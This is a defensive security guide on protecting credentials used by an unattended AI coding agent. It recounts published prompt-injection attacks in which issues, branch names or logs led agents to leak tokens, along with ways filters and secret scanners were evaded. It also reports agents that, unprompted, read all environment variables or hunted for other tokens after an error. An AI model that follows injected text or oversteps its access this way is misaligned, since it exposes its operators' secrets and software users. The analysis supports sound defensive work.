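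Scrubbing also leaves the original copy of the tokens in the parent process. Claude Code's Linux sandbox normally hides other processes by giving each command a new `/proc`, but it can't do this inside an ordinary unprivileged container. Anthropic offers a weaker setting for that case, which lets commands see the container's existing process information. The nightly job runs in a container and may need this setting, so a team that relies on scrubbing should test whether a command can still find the tokens. Anthropic's GitHub Action turns scrubbing on when a workflow accepts users without write access, though scrubbing has failed there.

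Magpie runs `gh` outside the sandbox, where it can read its stored GitHub token while sandboxed commands can't. This protects the token only if the team also limits what the agent can ask `gh` to do, because a standard command, `gh auth token`, prints the token. Anthropic warns that any command excluded from the sandbox runs with the user's full access, and that a broad exclusion covers everything the tool can do.

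### Secrets for the setup phase only

Some projects need a secret only before the agent starts, for example to download private packages from a registry that requires a token. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* says that in Codex's cloud service, a setup script can use the secrets a team has stored, and OpenAI removes them from the environment before the agent runs. Ordinary environment variables stay for the whole task. The setup script has internet access, but the agent is offline by default.

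The setup script can undo this protection by saving a secret to disk. In *Codex Cloud Environments*, Vaughan (2026) credited the design with preventing accidental leaks by the agent, but the article's example writes an npm token into npm's configuration. In the forum thread *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user described a script that puts a GitHub token into Git's settings to download private code. OpenAI removes the variable, but nothing in its description suggests that it also cleans up files like these, so the script should delete them as its last step.

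A file left in the container after setup may reach other people's tasks, because OpenAI saves the container's state for up to 12 hours and, on Business and Enterprise plans, shares that copy among everyone with access to the environment. Changing a secret in the settings automatically clears the copy.

Setup-only secrets also do little against a malicious package, because the installer may run the package's code during setup, when the token is present and the internet is available. The team can reduce the risk by giving the token only to the download command and blocking package scripts while it runs.

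The method doesn't suit every project. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, another forum user said that their Python code calls language models whenever it runs, so it needs API keys while Codex is testing it. OpenAI's ordinary environment variables would supply the keys, but the agent could read them.

Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* tells users not to add credentials to its cloud sessions, because there is no dedicated secrets store and anyone who uses an environment can read its variables and setup script. Anthropic also saves the disk after setup and reuses it for about seven days, so a token the script writes to a file can reappear in later sessions. For GitHub, Anthropic normally keeps the real token outside the session and gives the agent a placeholder. But if a user sets `GH_TOKEN` by hand, the real token goes into the session.

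The nightly team could divide its job in a similar way. One script would use the GitHub token to download the issues and the code, then start the agent without giving it the token. After the agent stopped, a second script would upload the changes and open the pull request. This second script should run outside the agent's container and avoid executing anything the agent could have edited, including Git hooks, which are scripts Git runs automatically. The agent could no longer look up an older issue partway through, and its container would still have to hold the model credential for the whole run.

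## How agents have revealed or misused credentials

Security researchers have repeatedly got agents to give away the credentials they run with. Most of the published cases are demonstrations that the researchers reported to the vendor before publishing, rather than thefts. But the products are widely used. *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in CI, reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub Actions. The search found about 2,200 for OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 for Google's. Some of these workflows probably run only for trusted colleagues, so the number open to strangers is smaller.

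### Issues and pull requests from strangers

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack he named "Comment and Control". Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. An outsider writes instructions in a GitHub issue or pull request. The agent reads them and posts the stolen credentials on GitHub, where the outsider collects them. An egress allowlist would not have stopped this, because these agents need access to GitHub.

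ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account. His first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action that checks pull requests for security flaws. The runner's environment held an Anthropic API key and the job's GitHub token. The action copied each pull request's title straight into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools, and passed every environment variable to Claude's process. Guan put instructions to run commands in a pull request's title. Claude ran them, and the action published their output, including both credentials, as a security finding in a comment. The output also went into the workflow log, where a maintainer would be less likely to notice it.

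Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. The company blocked the command Guan had used and added security advice to its documentation, while saying that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that other commands reveal the same information. He recommended listing the few tools an agent may use instead of those it may not. That works well for a code reviewer, which can do much of its job without a shell. It would help the nightly job less, because that job has to run the project's tests, which can execute any code.

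By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork (a separate copy of the repository, often an outsider's). Guan's first attack therefore works only on projects that have overridden this default, and ThreatCluster quotes him as saying that such projects exist. The default doesn't protect the nightly job, which starts on a schedule with both tokens in its container and then reads text written by strangers.

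Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on issues, had a similar weakness. Instructions in an issue and its comments led the agent to post its own Gemini API key in a public comment. Google accepted the report and paid a $1,337 bounty.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack because GitHub removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, scanned commits for secrets before uploading them, and restricted the agent's network access. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub stores but doesn't display. For the attack to work, someone on the project then had to assign the issue to Copilot, and that person would have seen only a harmless request.

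The filter, the scanner and the firewall all failed to stop the leak. The filter removed credentials from the shell's environment variables, but a shell command could still read them from the agent's main process and a helper process. The agent saved the output in a form that the scanner didn't recognize and uploaded it in a pull request, which the firewall had to allow. Four credentials leaked, including a GitHub personal access token.

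GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue. It reopened the report after he used Copilot's code to show that the filter was meant to prevent this exposure. GitHub then paid him $500, called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further. So the underlying problem remained at the time of Guan's post.

### The file-reading tool that Microsoft tested

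Anthropic's protection for shell commands in its GitHub Action was stronger than Copilot's filter. The action runs the commands in a sandbox and also scrubs credentials when outsiders can trigger the workflow. Microsoft tested that configuration in a lab and reported in June 2026 that Claude's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in Claude Code's own process, which still had the Anthropic API key among its variables.

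The researchers used text of the kind an outsider could post in an issue to get Claude to open the system file that lists those variables. Claude tends to avoid printing credentials, and GitHub's scanner looks for known key formats. The researchers got past both by disguising the purpose of the request and having Claude alter the key before printing it. Depending on the workflow, an attacker could then have extracted the key through a web request, an issue comment or the log. The attacker could have checked which of these were available, because a public repository's workflow files are also public.

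Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it six days later in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now refuses to open some sensitive files under `/proc`. This protects the variables but not a token that a team has written to an ordinary file, so the permission rules for that tool still matter. A team that pins its nightly container to an older version of Claude Code does not have the fix.

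The researchers had an AI model probe the running action from outside for an hour and learned nothing useful. They found the flaw after they gave the model the action's code and the software library it uses, and directed its work. An attacker could do the same, because anyone can download both.

Microsoft started this research after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories. In one, an issue disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature led an agent to add malicious code to a documentation page and open a pull request. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page would have stolen visitors' session tokens. The repository was a fork of a large documentation project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test which instructions worked.

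The attacker in that attempt needed only the agent's existing permission to open pull requests, so no credential had to leave the agent's environment. The nightly job has the same permission, so keeping its GitHub token secret would not prevent this attack. The developer who reviews the pull request in the morning would have to catch it.

### Novee's tests of the default settings

Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, attacked the vendors' own repositories with their default settings, so the vendors could not blame a user's bad configuration, as they can for some of the other reports. He presented the full results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, as Witts (2026) reported in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

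At Anthropic, an injected instruction in an issue let Meged run code on the runner, read any file and steal both GitHub and Anthropic credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. Claude Code put each shell command through 23 checks, but they treated part of one Git command as harmless text, which Git would run as a program. Anthropic patched the flaw, and Meged found another. After Anthropic removed the shell, he still got secrets out through read commands that Claude Code approved automatically. His last route used the public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which few teams would think of when deciding which sites an agent may contact.

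Google's Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of the commands it started, but those commands could still read them from the parent process. Copilot's filter had failed for the same reason. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust.

OpenAI's Codex workflow ran the agent twice in the same workspace, with more privileges the second time. An attacker could get the first run to write to `agents.md`, a file of project instructions that the second run would load as trusted. OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of these flaws.

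Even if the team splits the nightly job into two scripts, the Codex flaw can expose the GitHub token to the attacker's text. This happens if the script that uploads the changes starts another agent in the same directory.

Meged found a common cause in which one part of a product marks something as safe, and a later part relies on that mark despite having more power than the first part assumed. He advised security teams to read the defaults rather than the documentation.

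An agent may also trust a stranger's file because of the file's name. *GitInject* describes attacks in which a pull request adds a configuration file for the agent. If the workflow checks out the pull request before starting the agent, the agent loads the file as project guidance and gives it more weight than an ordinary comment. The agent may then reveal secrets or overlook a bug.

Some project files can cause code to run without the model deciding to run it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code processing a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a repository's settings file defined a command that ran automatically at startup. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user agrees to trust the folder. Nobody is there to make that decision during an unattended run, so the nightly team should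 build the agent's settings into the container image and check out only its own main branch.

### Instructions that the user pastes in

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the attacker's text reached Claude as the user's own request, rather than as content as in the cases above. Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. It could make web requests and read `~/.aws/credentials`, a file in the employee's home directory where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys.

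Defenses against prompt injection generally depend on a mismatch between the user's request and the agent's actions. If a user asks for a dependency update and a README contains an instruction to upload a key, the model or a classifier can detect that the upload is unrelated to the request. In the exercise, sending the credentials was part of the assigned task, so a check that compared Claude's actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch.

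A classifier could instead have a fixed rule against sending credentials to unfamiliar addresses, whoever asks, and this would probably catch some cases. But developers sometimes have legitimate reasons to send a credential to an unfamiliar address, such as when they set up a new server, and a classifier has to guess which requests are genuine. Blocking access to the file or the address does not depend on that guess.

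All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably a good attack works once written, but not what share of such prompts would succeed or how many employees would paste them.

In an unattended nightly job, the agent treats a saved prompt as the user's request, so anyone who can edit that prompt can do what the phisher did. If the prompt is in the repository, a pull request that changes it deserves as much scrutiny as one that changes the login code. A prompt template copied from a website deserves the same scrutiny.

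While Anthropic staff were discussing the exercise, someone posted the working prompt in Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A team investigating a suspicious issue should be similarly careful about pasting its text into another issue, where the nightly job would read it again.

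### Flaws in the software around the model

An ordinary programming mistake in the service that runs an agent can also leak a credential. In March 2026, Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, disclosed such a flaw in OpenAI's Codex. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), Codex runs its cloud tasks in OpenAI-managed containers. Each container authenticates to GitHub with a short-lived token to copy the project's code.

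Codex didn't properly check the name of the Git branch it was working on. According to SecurityWeek, someone who could create a branch could give it a name that ran as a command inside the container and retrieved the token. The researchers also found a way to keep the command from showing in the user interface. The attack didn't depend on persuading the model, so resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it.

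The researchers found a second token at risk. When someone mentions Codex in a comment or a pull request, OpenAI creates another container to review the code. An attacker could use a malicious branch name to steal an installation access token from that container, according to SC Media. GitHub issues these tokens to apps that an account or organization has installed, and one token may cover several repositories. MEA Tech Watch's *AI Coding Agent Flaw Exposed* notes that the impact extended beyond a single user because Codex works with every repository the user has connected.

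BeyondTrust told OpenAI about the problem in December 2025, and OpenAI made its first fixes within a week. The company added stricter input checks, made the shell treat branch names as text, and tightened its controls on the tokens, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*.

These tokens were short-lived, which limited how long a thief could use each one. A short lifetime helps less when the thief can repeat the theft, as was possible here. A malicious branch keeps its name, so every new task on it could have given the thief a new token. The thief could also have automated the theft and used each token within seconds.

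Claude Code can save passwords in project files, a problem reporters described in November 2026. When it asks to run a command, a developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the approved command, often word for word, in a settings file in the project folder, along with any password the command contains. Developers have uploaded thousands of these settings files to public repositories.

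The security company Apiiro found more than 104,000 copies of the file on GitHub, and 1,122 of them (about 1%) contained real secrets, according to InternetUA's *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (2026). Apiiro found more secrets in old versions of the files and, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), in chat transcripts that developers had stored in their repositories. The secrets included database passwords, server logins and Amazon cloud keys. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, counted 31,088 different secrets, of which 5,343 (17%) still worked when it found them.

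Developers made most of these mistakes themselves, but in 263 repositories the agent or its GitHub Action committed the secrets. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved full commands in a project file by default. Anthropic advises against committing the file in its documentation, but Claude Code does not exclude it automatically for the whole repository. InternetUA reports that users raised the problem as early as August 2025 and that Anthropic closed many of their reports without fixing it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, has since said the team is considering built-in secret scanning and changes to how permissions work.

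An unattended run can publish such a file, though it can't create one by asking, since nobody is there to answer. If a developer's settings file ends up in the folder where the nightly agent works, and the agent commits everything there, the developer's passwords go into the pull request. The team should add the file to the project's ignore list and have the upload script reject it. If a secret has already gone out, the team has to replace it, because Git keeps the old version of the file in its history even after the file is deleted.

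### Agents that expose credentials on their own initiative

Some agents have exposed credentials without an attacker or a mistaken instruction. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed working passwords. The assistant later reported that it had leaked production passwords and HR tokens after reading entire configuration files over ten sessions.

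An agent's confession is weak evidence of what it did, because a language model can give a plausible but wrong account of its own actions. A log of its commands would be better evidence. The behavior is still believable, because it closely resembles the case in Anthropic's internal log in which an agent hit an authentication error and started searching for other tokens. A developer who couldn't find a setting might also list the environment variables, but would be less likely to copy the whole list into a report.

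Udinmwen attributes the repetition over ten sessions to agents' lack of institutional memory, which leads them to ignore past warnings. This matters for scheduled work because the nightly agent starts each run knowing only what is in its prompt and files. Unless a developer adds a correction to one of these, the agent is likely to repeat the behavior on the next run.

A written rule helps, but the agent can still break it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run, so it misses roughly one in six. A missing configuration file also stays missing until someone fixes it, which gives the agent the same reason to search each night.

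The team can give the agent less reason to use another credential by having the start script check that every file and variable the job needs is present, and stop with a clear error if one is missing. If the check fails, the night's work doesn't get done, but the agent never starts in a situation where another credential looks like the solution.

### What the resistance figures mean for a nightly job

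In contrast to these cases, some measured rates of successful prompt injection are very low. In a benchmark by the AI security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time. The measured rate is lower even though the attackers could adapt, perhaps because some of the test scenarios resist nearly every attack while a few are much weaker.

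For a job that runs every night, the relevant figure is the attack's success rate over many attempts. If an attacker filed one malicious issue a day for a year, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the probability of at least one success would be about 31%. If the benchmark's rate of 5–6% per hundred attempts held all year, it would be 17–20%. Both are rough estimates. A team would probably notice a stranger who filed hundreds of odd issues, but the attacker could use several accounts or put the instructions where GitHub doesn't display them. Even a 17% chance is high for a token that can change software other people install.

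Newer models may well do better, but the published evidence can't yet show by how much. All 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs evaluation failed, which would happen about half the time if the true success rate were 0.1%, and about 6% of the time if it were 0.4%. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out the same risk over a year.

An agent can be far more vulnerable in a particular setup than on average in a benchmark. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes an attack called GhostJacking, in which an attacker puts instructions in a malicious web request that a firewall blocks and logs. When someone later asks an agent to review the log, the agent may follow those instructions. Claude Code did so 90% of the time in a configuration that the vendor recommended. Adversa AI sells security products and is summarizing other people's research, so the exact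 figure deserves some caution. A similar attack is plausible against the nightly job, because its agent reads error messages and test output that may contain a stranger's text.

The measured rates run from 0% in one evaluation to 96% in Anthropic's phishing exercise. Much of the difference probably comes from how closely the attacker's instruction resembles the agent's assigned work. An agent that fixes reported bugs every night is supposed to act on strangers' descriptions, so an attacker can present a harmful step as part of reproducing a bug. A team can't tell in advance which rate applies to its own job, so planning around the lowest one would be unwise.

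A successful attack may also go unnoticed. Anthropic points out that when a malicious tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. The attack can also affect later runs if the team saves the agent's memory or working files, because any malicious instruction in them loads again each time. Starting each run in a fresh container prevents this, except for anything the agent has written to the repository and a developer has merged.

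Better instructions can lower the risk somewhat. Microsoft recommends that operators use the system prompt (their standing instructions to the model) to tell the model that issues, comments and file contents are untrusted data, and to name the workflow's one task. It regards this as one layer of defense that stops simple attacks.

For the design of the job itself, Microsoft recommends a guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow should never combine all three of these abilities:

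- processing untrusted input
- reaching secrets or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside

The original nightly job has all three, since it reads strangers' issues, holds two tokens, and can upload code. To stop reading strangers' issues, the team would have to ignore bug reports from the public or have a developer approve each one during the day. Blocking all uploads would leave the agent unable to call its own model. The team can do the most about the tokens. Splitting the job can take the GitHub token out of the agent's container, though the model credential remains there.

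## What a leaked token permits and for how long

If one of the nightly job's tokens leaks, the damage depends on what the token allows and how long it keeps working. A rough estimate is the harm a thief can do in a day times the number of days the thief can use the token.

That number of days is the exposure window, the time between a token's theft and the moment it stops working. A token stops working when it expires or when someone revokes it, whichever comes first:

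exposure window = the smaller of (the token's remaining life) and (the time to detect the theft and revoke the token)

Suppose a thief copies the one-year Claude token when it has 200 days left. The thief can use it for 11 days if the team notices after ten days and revokes it a day later, or for all 200 days if nobody notices. A one-hour token gives the thief at most an hour, even if the team never notices.

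### The theft at METR

In March 2026, a model API key was stolen from METR, an AI safety research organization that evaluates new models. METR published an account of the theft on August 31 (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal machine rented from Amazon and directing them through a web dashboard. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the public internet, behind a Google login. The dashboard was "vibe-coded" (written by an AI model from plain-language requests), and a flaw in it turned off the login without warning. For several days, anyone who found the site could use it. METR suspects that the thief was searching public records of new websites for names that suggested AI agents.

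A thief got a METR API key by asking an agent for it. They also added an SSH key to the machine, which would let them log in again later. Over three weeks, they used model credits worth about $600,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, that figure is the credits' commercial value rather than money METR lost, because the model's developer had provided them for free. The key worked only for publicly available models, and METR believes the thief saw nothing sensitive.

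An unusual bill often reveals a stolen model key, but METR wasn't paying for these credits and couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key. Its evaluations regularly use huge amounts of model output, so heavy use didn't look strange. Staff were used to seeing rate-limit errors, which a vendor returns when an account sends too many requests, and many had turned out to be insignificant. METR's usage dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all staff at the time.

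Once staff realized that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation, they traced it to the researcher's machine. They revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the machine, copied its disk for investigation and replaced every credential on it. They also wiped the researcher's laptop.

METR has since tightened its rules for putting its credentials on personal machines, and it reviews applications before researchers make them public. It added spending alerts to keys where it could, began monitoring for unusual key use, and worked to remove the false alarms that had led staff to ignore errors. It also shortened its credentials' lifetimes and reduced some of their permissions.

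### What a shorter lifetime would save

The thief in the METR case used about $28,600 of credits a day. If a token is equally likely to be stolen at any point in its life, half of that life remains on average. At that rate, a theft that is never detected would cost the token's owner an average of about $5.2 million for a one-year token, $430,000 for a 30-day token and $600 for a one-hour token.

These figures assume that the thief uses the token at a constant rate, that no spending cap stops them, and that they can't get a replacement when it expires. The last assumption matters most for the one-hour token. METR's thief could log in to the machine, so they could have taken a new token every hour until METR shut them out.

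The saving also depends on how quickly the owner would have revoked the token anyway. The table shows the average loss at METR's daily rate under the same assumptions.

| Token lifetime | Nobody detects the theft | Owner revokes after three weeks | Owner revokes after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $5.2 million | $580,000 | $28,500 |
| 30 days | $430,000 | $390,000 | $28,100 |
| Seven days | $100,000 | $100,000 | $26,500 |
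| One hour | $600 | $600 | $600 |

Shortening a token's lifetime from one year to 30 days helps a great deal if the team might never notice a theft, but hardly at all if the team always revokes a stolen token within a day. To help in both cases, a token has to expire faster than the team can react, which in practice means within hours.

A small company in Mexico had an even higher daily rate than METR. In February 2026, someone used its Google key to run up an $82,314 bill in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The company normally spent about $180 a month. It asked Google to reduce the bill but had not received an adjustment by early March.

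Bills that large are mainly a risk with API keys. The nightly job's one-year Claude token draws on a subscription with usage limits, so a thief could use up the allowance but could not run up such a bill unless the team had agreed to pay for usage beyond the plan.

### What each kind of token exposes

A token that can only make model requests exposes the owner's quota, money and standing with the vendor. If the thief uses up the quota, the nightly job may fail. If the thief uses the model for something the vendor prohibits, the activity appears under the team's account, which the vendor might suspend.

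The harm also depends on which models the token can use. METR applies stricter controls to keys for unreleased models, or for models without their usual safeguards, than to keys for public models. In May 2026 it faced a second group of attackers who may have been seeking access to advanced models.

An API key may also give access to data stored with the vendor. *Living off the AI*, by the security company Darktrace, describes a lab demonstration with a stolen Anthropic credential. The researchers left tasks in an Anthropic memory store, which holds text files that let agents remember things between sessions. A copy of Claude Code on the victim's machine carried out the tasks and wrote the results back to the store. It also uploaded a 1 GB file to Anthropic's file storage, where the researchers could collect it.

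All of this traffic went to Anthropic's address, so it looked like a coding agent at work. The nightly job's egress allowlist has to permit that address, so it would not stop such traffic. Anthropic's fix for Claude Cowork rejects any credential other than the session's own. That fix probably would not have helped either, because the stolen credential belonged to the victim.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* that the demonstration required an attacker who had already broken into a developer's machine, and that Darktrace had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The demonstration did not rely on a flaw in Anthropic's platform. A Darktrace executive told Zorz that a standard API key can reach memory stores but OAuth credentials cannot. This gives the nightly team another reason to prefer the one-year token, an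 OAuth credential, to an API key.

A GitHub token with write access can do the most harm, because its holder can change code that other people install. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for credentials that developers had published by mistake and found 119 working GitHub tokens. Together, the tokens could change 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Twenty could alter CI workflows, and 20 could publish packages. Individual tokens reached between zero and 3,496 repositories.

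Owners may not know how much their tokens allow. One of the 119 belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters, which many manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer first told the researchers that the token could only read public repositories. After checking, the developer acknowledged that the token had full access, revoked it, and found no sign of misuse.

Multiplying a daily rate by the exposure window works poorly for a token like this, because a thief may need to use it only once. Aqua Security's Trivy is a security scanner that many projects run in their CI workflows. In late February 2026, attackers took a privileged token from Trivy's GitHub automation, according to the company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). On March 19 they used stolen credentials to replace released versions of the scanner's files with ones that stole secrets. The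 Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, but any project that had run an altered version by then had to treat every secret its runner could access as stolen.

Automation speeds up the misuse of stolen tokens. In August 2026, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) used stolen npm tokens to add itself to other packages that each victim could publish. It spread from about ten packages to several hundred within hours, according to *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026). Even a publishing token that expired after an hour could have helped it spread, so for tokens that can publish or change code, a narrow scope matters at least as much as a short life.

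### How long leaked secrets stay valid

Many owners leave leaked secrets working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested secrets that the company had found in public GitHub code and confirmed as working in 2022. In January 2026, 64% of them still worked.

GitGuardian found that 66% of secrets from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025 were still valid. The comparison is imperfect because these are different groups of secrets, but it suggests that owners who don't revoke a leaked secret within the first year or so seldom do it later. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, so it has an interest in alarming figures. Still, it plausibly explains the delay by saying that teams are afraid replacing a secret will break a working system. That risk is less serious for a nightly job, because a mistake would probably mean only one missed night.

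Demir and colleagues found something similar on websites. The 1,748 working credentials they identified for 14 services had been public for an average of 12 months. They started with credentials that still worked in September 2025 and searched older copies of the same pages, so the average leaves out credentials that owners had already revoked.

The researchers then emailed the owners about the exposed credentials. Within two weeks, the number of credentials visible on the websites fell by half, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Many owners apparently thought deleting a credential from the page was enough, although it might remain in an archived copy.

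GitGuardian also analyzed what an earlier npm worm had stolen from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were CI runners. The worm had collected 33,185 different secrets, and at least 3,760 (11%) still worked when GitGuardian checked. This percentage isn't comparable to the 64% figure, which counts only secrets that GitGuardian had previously confirmed as working. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine. Revoking a secret makes every copy useless, while a team that tries to delete the copies will probably miss some.

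Some teams are slow to act even after they suspect a leak. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published survey results in which 24% of respondents took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. Such a delay would not matter for a one-hour token, because it would already have expired.

### Noticing a theft

A nightly job is easier to monitor than METR's evaluations because it runs on one machine, starts at two in the morning, and uses the model about the same amount each night. A request at noon, or from an unfamiliar address, is suspicious even if it costs almost nothing.

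Darktrace used this kind of evidence in June 2026 to flag the misuse of an Amazon cloud account. The account made a request it hadn't made for at least three months, from an address in Vietnam, whereas its earlier activity had come mostly from Amazon's own addresses (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For the nightly job, a short script could compare the times and addresses in GitHub's and the model vendor's logs with the job's schedule, if the team's plan provides those details. The script would miss a thief who misused the token from inside the container during the run.

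Usage alerts are simpler to set up but depend on someone reading them. If an alert goes out at 2 a.m. and nobody sees it until 9 a.m., a thief at METR's rate uses another $8,300 of credits. A spending cap works while everyone is asleep, if the vendor enforces it promptly. A cap of $500 a month would have left the company in Mexico room for its normal $180 and prevented nearly all of its loss. A thief who reaches the cap also stops the nightly job, but that failure is at least a clear sign that something is wrong.

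These signs are easier to interpret when each workflow has its own key. If five jobs share a key, one job's unusual use may be hidden in the total, and revoking the key stops all five. With separate keys, the team knows which container to investigate and can revoke only that job's key. It can also revoke a job's key when it retires the job, so that no working credential is left unmonitored.

Secret scanning can detect a leak before anyone uses the credential. GitHub searches public repositories for Claude API keys and notifies Anthropic when it finds one. Anthropic then deactivates the key automatically and emails the user. This removes the human delay that Demir and colleagues measured, but only for keys that appear in public code. In the METR case, the thief got the key directly from an agent, so such a scanner had nothing to find. GitGuardian reports that about 28% of the leaks it handles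 occur entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, so a team whose agents write to those tools should scan them too.

The team can also plant a decoy credential, or honeytoken, which gives access to nothing but sends an alert when someone tries to use it. A fake cloud key in the nightly container would work well because the job has no reason to touch it. A malicious package that collects every secret in the container would take the decoy too, and the thief might test it before the team noticed anything else. An agent that looks for other credentials after an error could also trigger the alert, and the team would want to know about that. A thief who takes only the model token would not trigger it.

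### Replacing a stolen token

Testing a new token before revoking the old one is sensible for a planned replacement, but after a theft it gives the thief extra time. Anthropic recommends revoking an API key immediately if its owner suspects that someone else has it. The nightly team can revoke its token right away and create the new one later in the day.

If the thief still has access to the machine, however, they can steal the new token too. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on March 1, after the first theft, but missed some, and the attackers used credentials that still worked for the attack on March 19. The security company Mondoo notes that the team revoked credentials over a few days instead of all at once. During that time, the attackers could have used an old token to steal the new ones. A team should therefore revoke everything the thief could have reached before putting any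 new secret in the same place.

The August npm worm is another reason to be careful about the order. On infected machines it installed a program that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If GitHub rejected the token, the program ran a command that the attacker could change remotely, so nobody could know in advance whether it would delete files, reinfect the machine or do nothing.

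Marinho, who wrote about the worm for the SANS Internet Storm Center, therefore advised victims to disconnect the machine from the network first, then preserve the evidence, remove the malicious software, and only then revoke the tokens. Without a connection, the program never receives the rejection that triggers the command, and it can't send out more data. He presents this order as an exception and says that revoking first had been right in almost every similar incident he had worked on.

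The drawback of waiting is that a thief elsewhere can keep using the stolen copy while the team cleans the machine. If the nightly job's rented machine is the only one affected, the team can avoid most of the delay by revoking the tokens as soon as the machine is offline, and then rebuilding it instead of reconnecting it. A reasonable order would be:

1. Stop the schedule and disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it running because its memory may hold evidence.
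2. Save the logs, the agent's transcripts and a copy of the disk.
3. From a different, clean machine, revoke both tokens and any other credential the container could reach.
4. Confirm that each service now rejects the old tokens.
5. Rebuild the machine and fix the leak before creating new tokens.
6. Check everything the old tokens did since the earliest date they could have leaked.

Skipping the fourth step caused trouble for Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name. In December 2025 Cline set up a workflow in which Claude read strangers' GitHub issues and could run commands. A security researcher reported on January 1 that an attacker could use this workflow to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Cline did not act on the report until he made the problem public on February 9, according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026).

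Cline then began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes, but someone deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked npm's management page for the organization, saw no active tokens listed, and concluded that they had finished. The exposed token did not appear on that page and still worked. Eight days later, someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours, and its only change was to install another open-source project, which was harmless in itself.

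Cline had a warning for 39 days before it acted, and the token worked for another eight days after Cline thought it had solved the problem. The exposure window therefore has to include the time to revoke a token as well as the time to detect the leak. Cline now tests a credential after revoking it instead of relying on a dashboard.

### What revocation leaves running

Revoking a token makes the service reject new requests that use it, but work that has already started may continue. After revoking a stolen Codex token, for example, a team should also look for active runs and stop them.

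Revoking a token also doesn't end any other access the thief has gained. Revoking METR's API key would not have removed the SSH key the thief had added to the machine. With a GitHub token that has administrative permissions, a thief might add a new key or invite another account. The Trivy attackers returned on March 22, three days after the team had contained the main attack, and published more malicious software and some of Aqua's internal code.

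Revocation can't undo changes the thief has already made. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the npm token, but people who had installed the altered version still had to remove the extra program themselves. Cline also compared every npm package it had released since December 21 with its corresponding source code and found no other unauthorized versions.

For the nightly job, the team would need to review every branch, pull request and release that the GitHub token could have changed, and compare the changes with the agent's saved transcripts. Any change missing from the transcripts probably came from someone else, but the team would also need to review the recorded changes, because the thief may have persuaded the agent to make them.

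## Limiting what the token can do and in whose name

Narrower limits on a token reduce the damage a thief can do with it and how much the team has to check for changes afterward. The team sets most of these limits when it creates the token. It can restrict the token by action (reading issues but not editing them), by resource (one repository), by environment (a separate key for each workflow) and by budget (a monthly spending cap).

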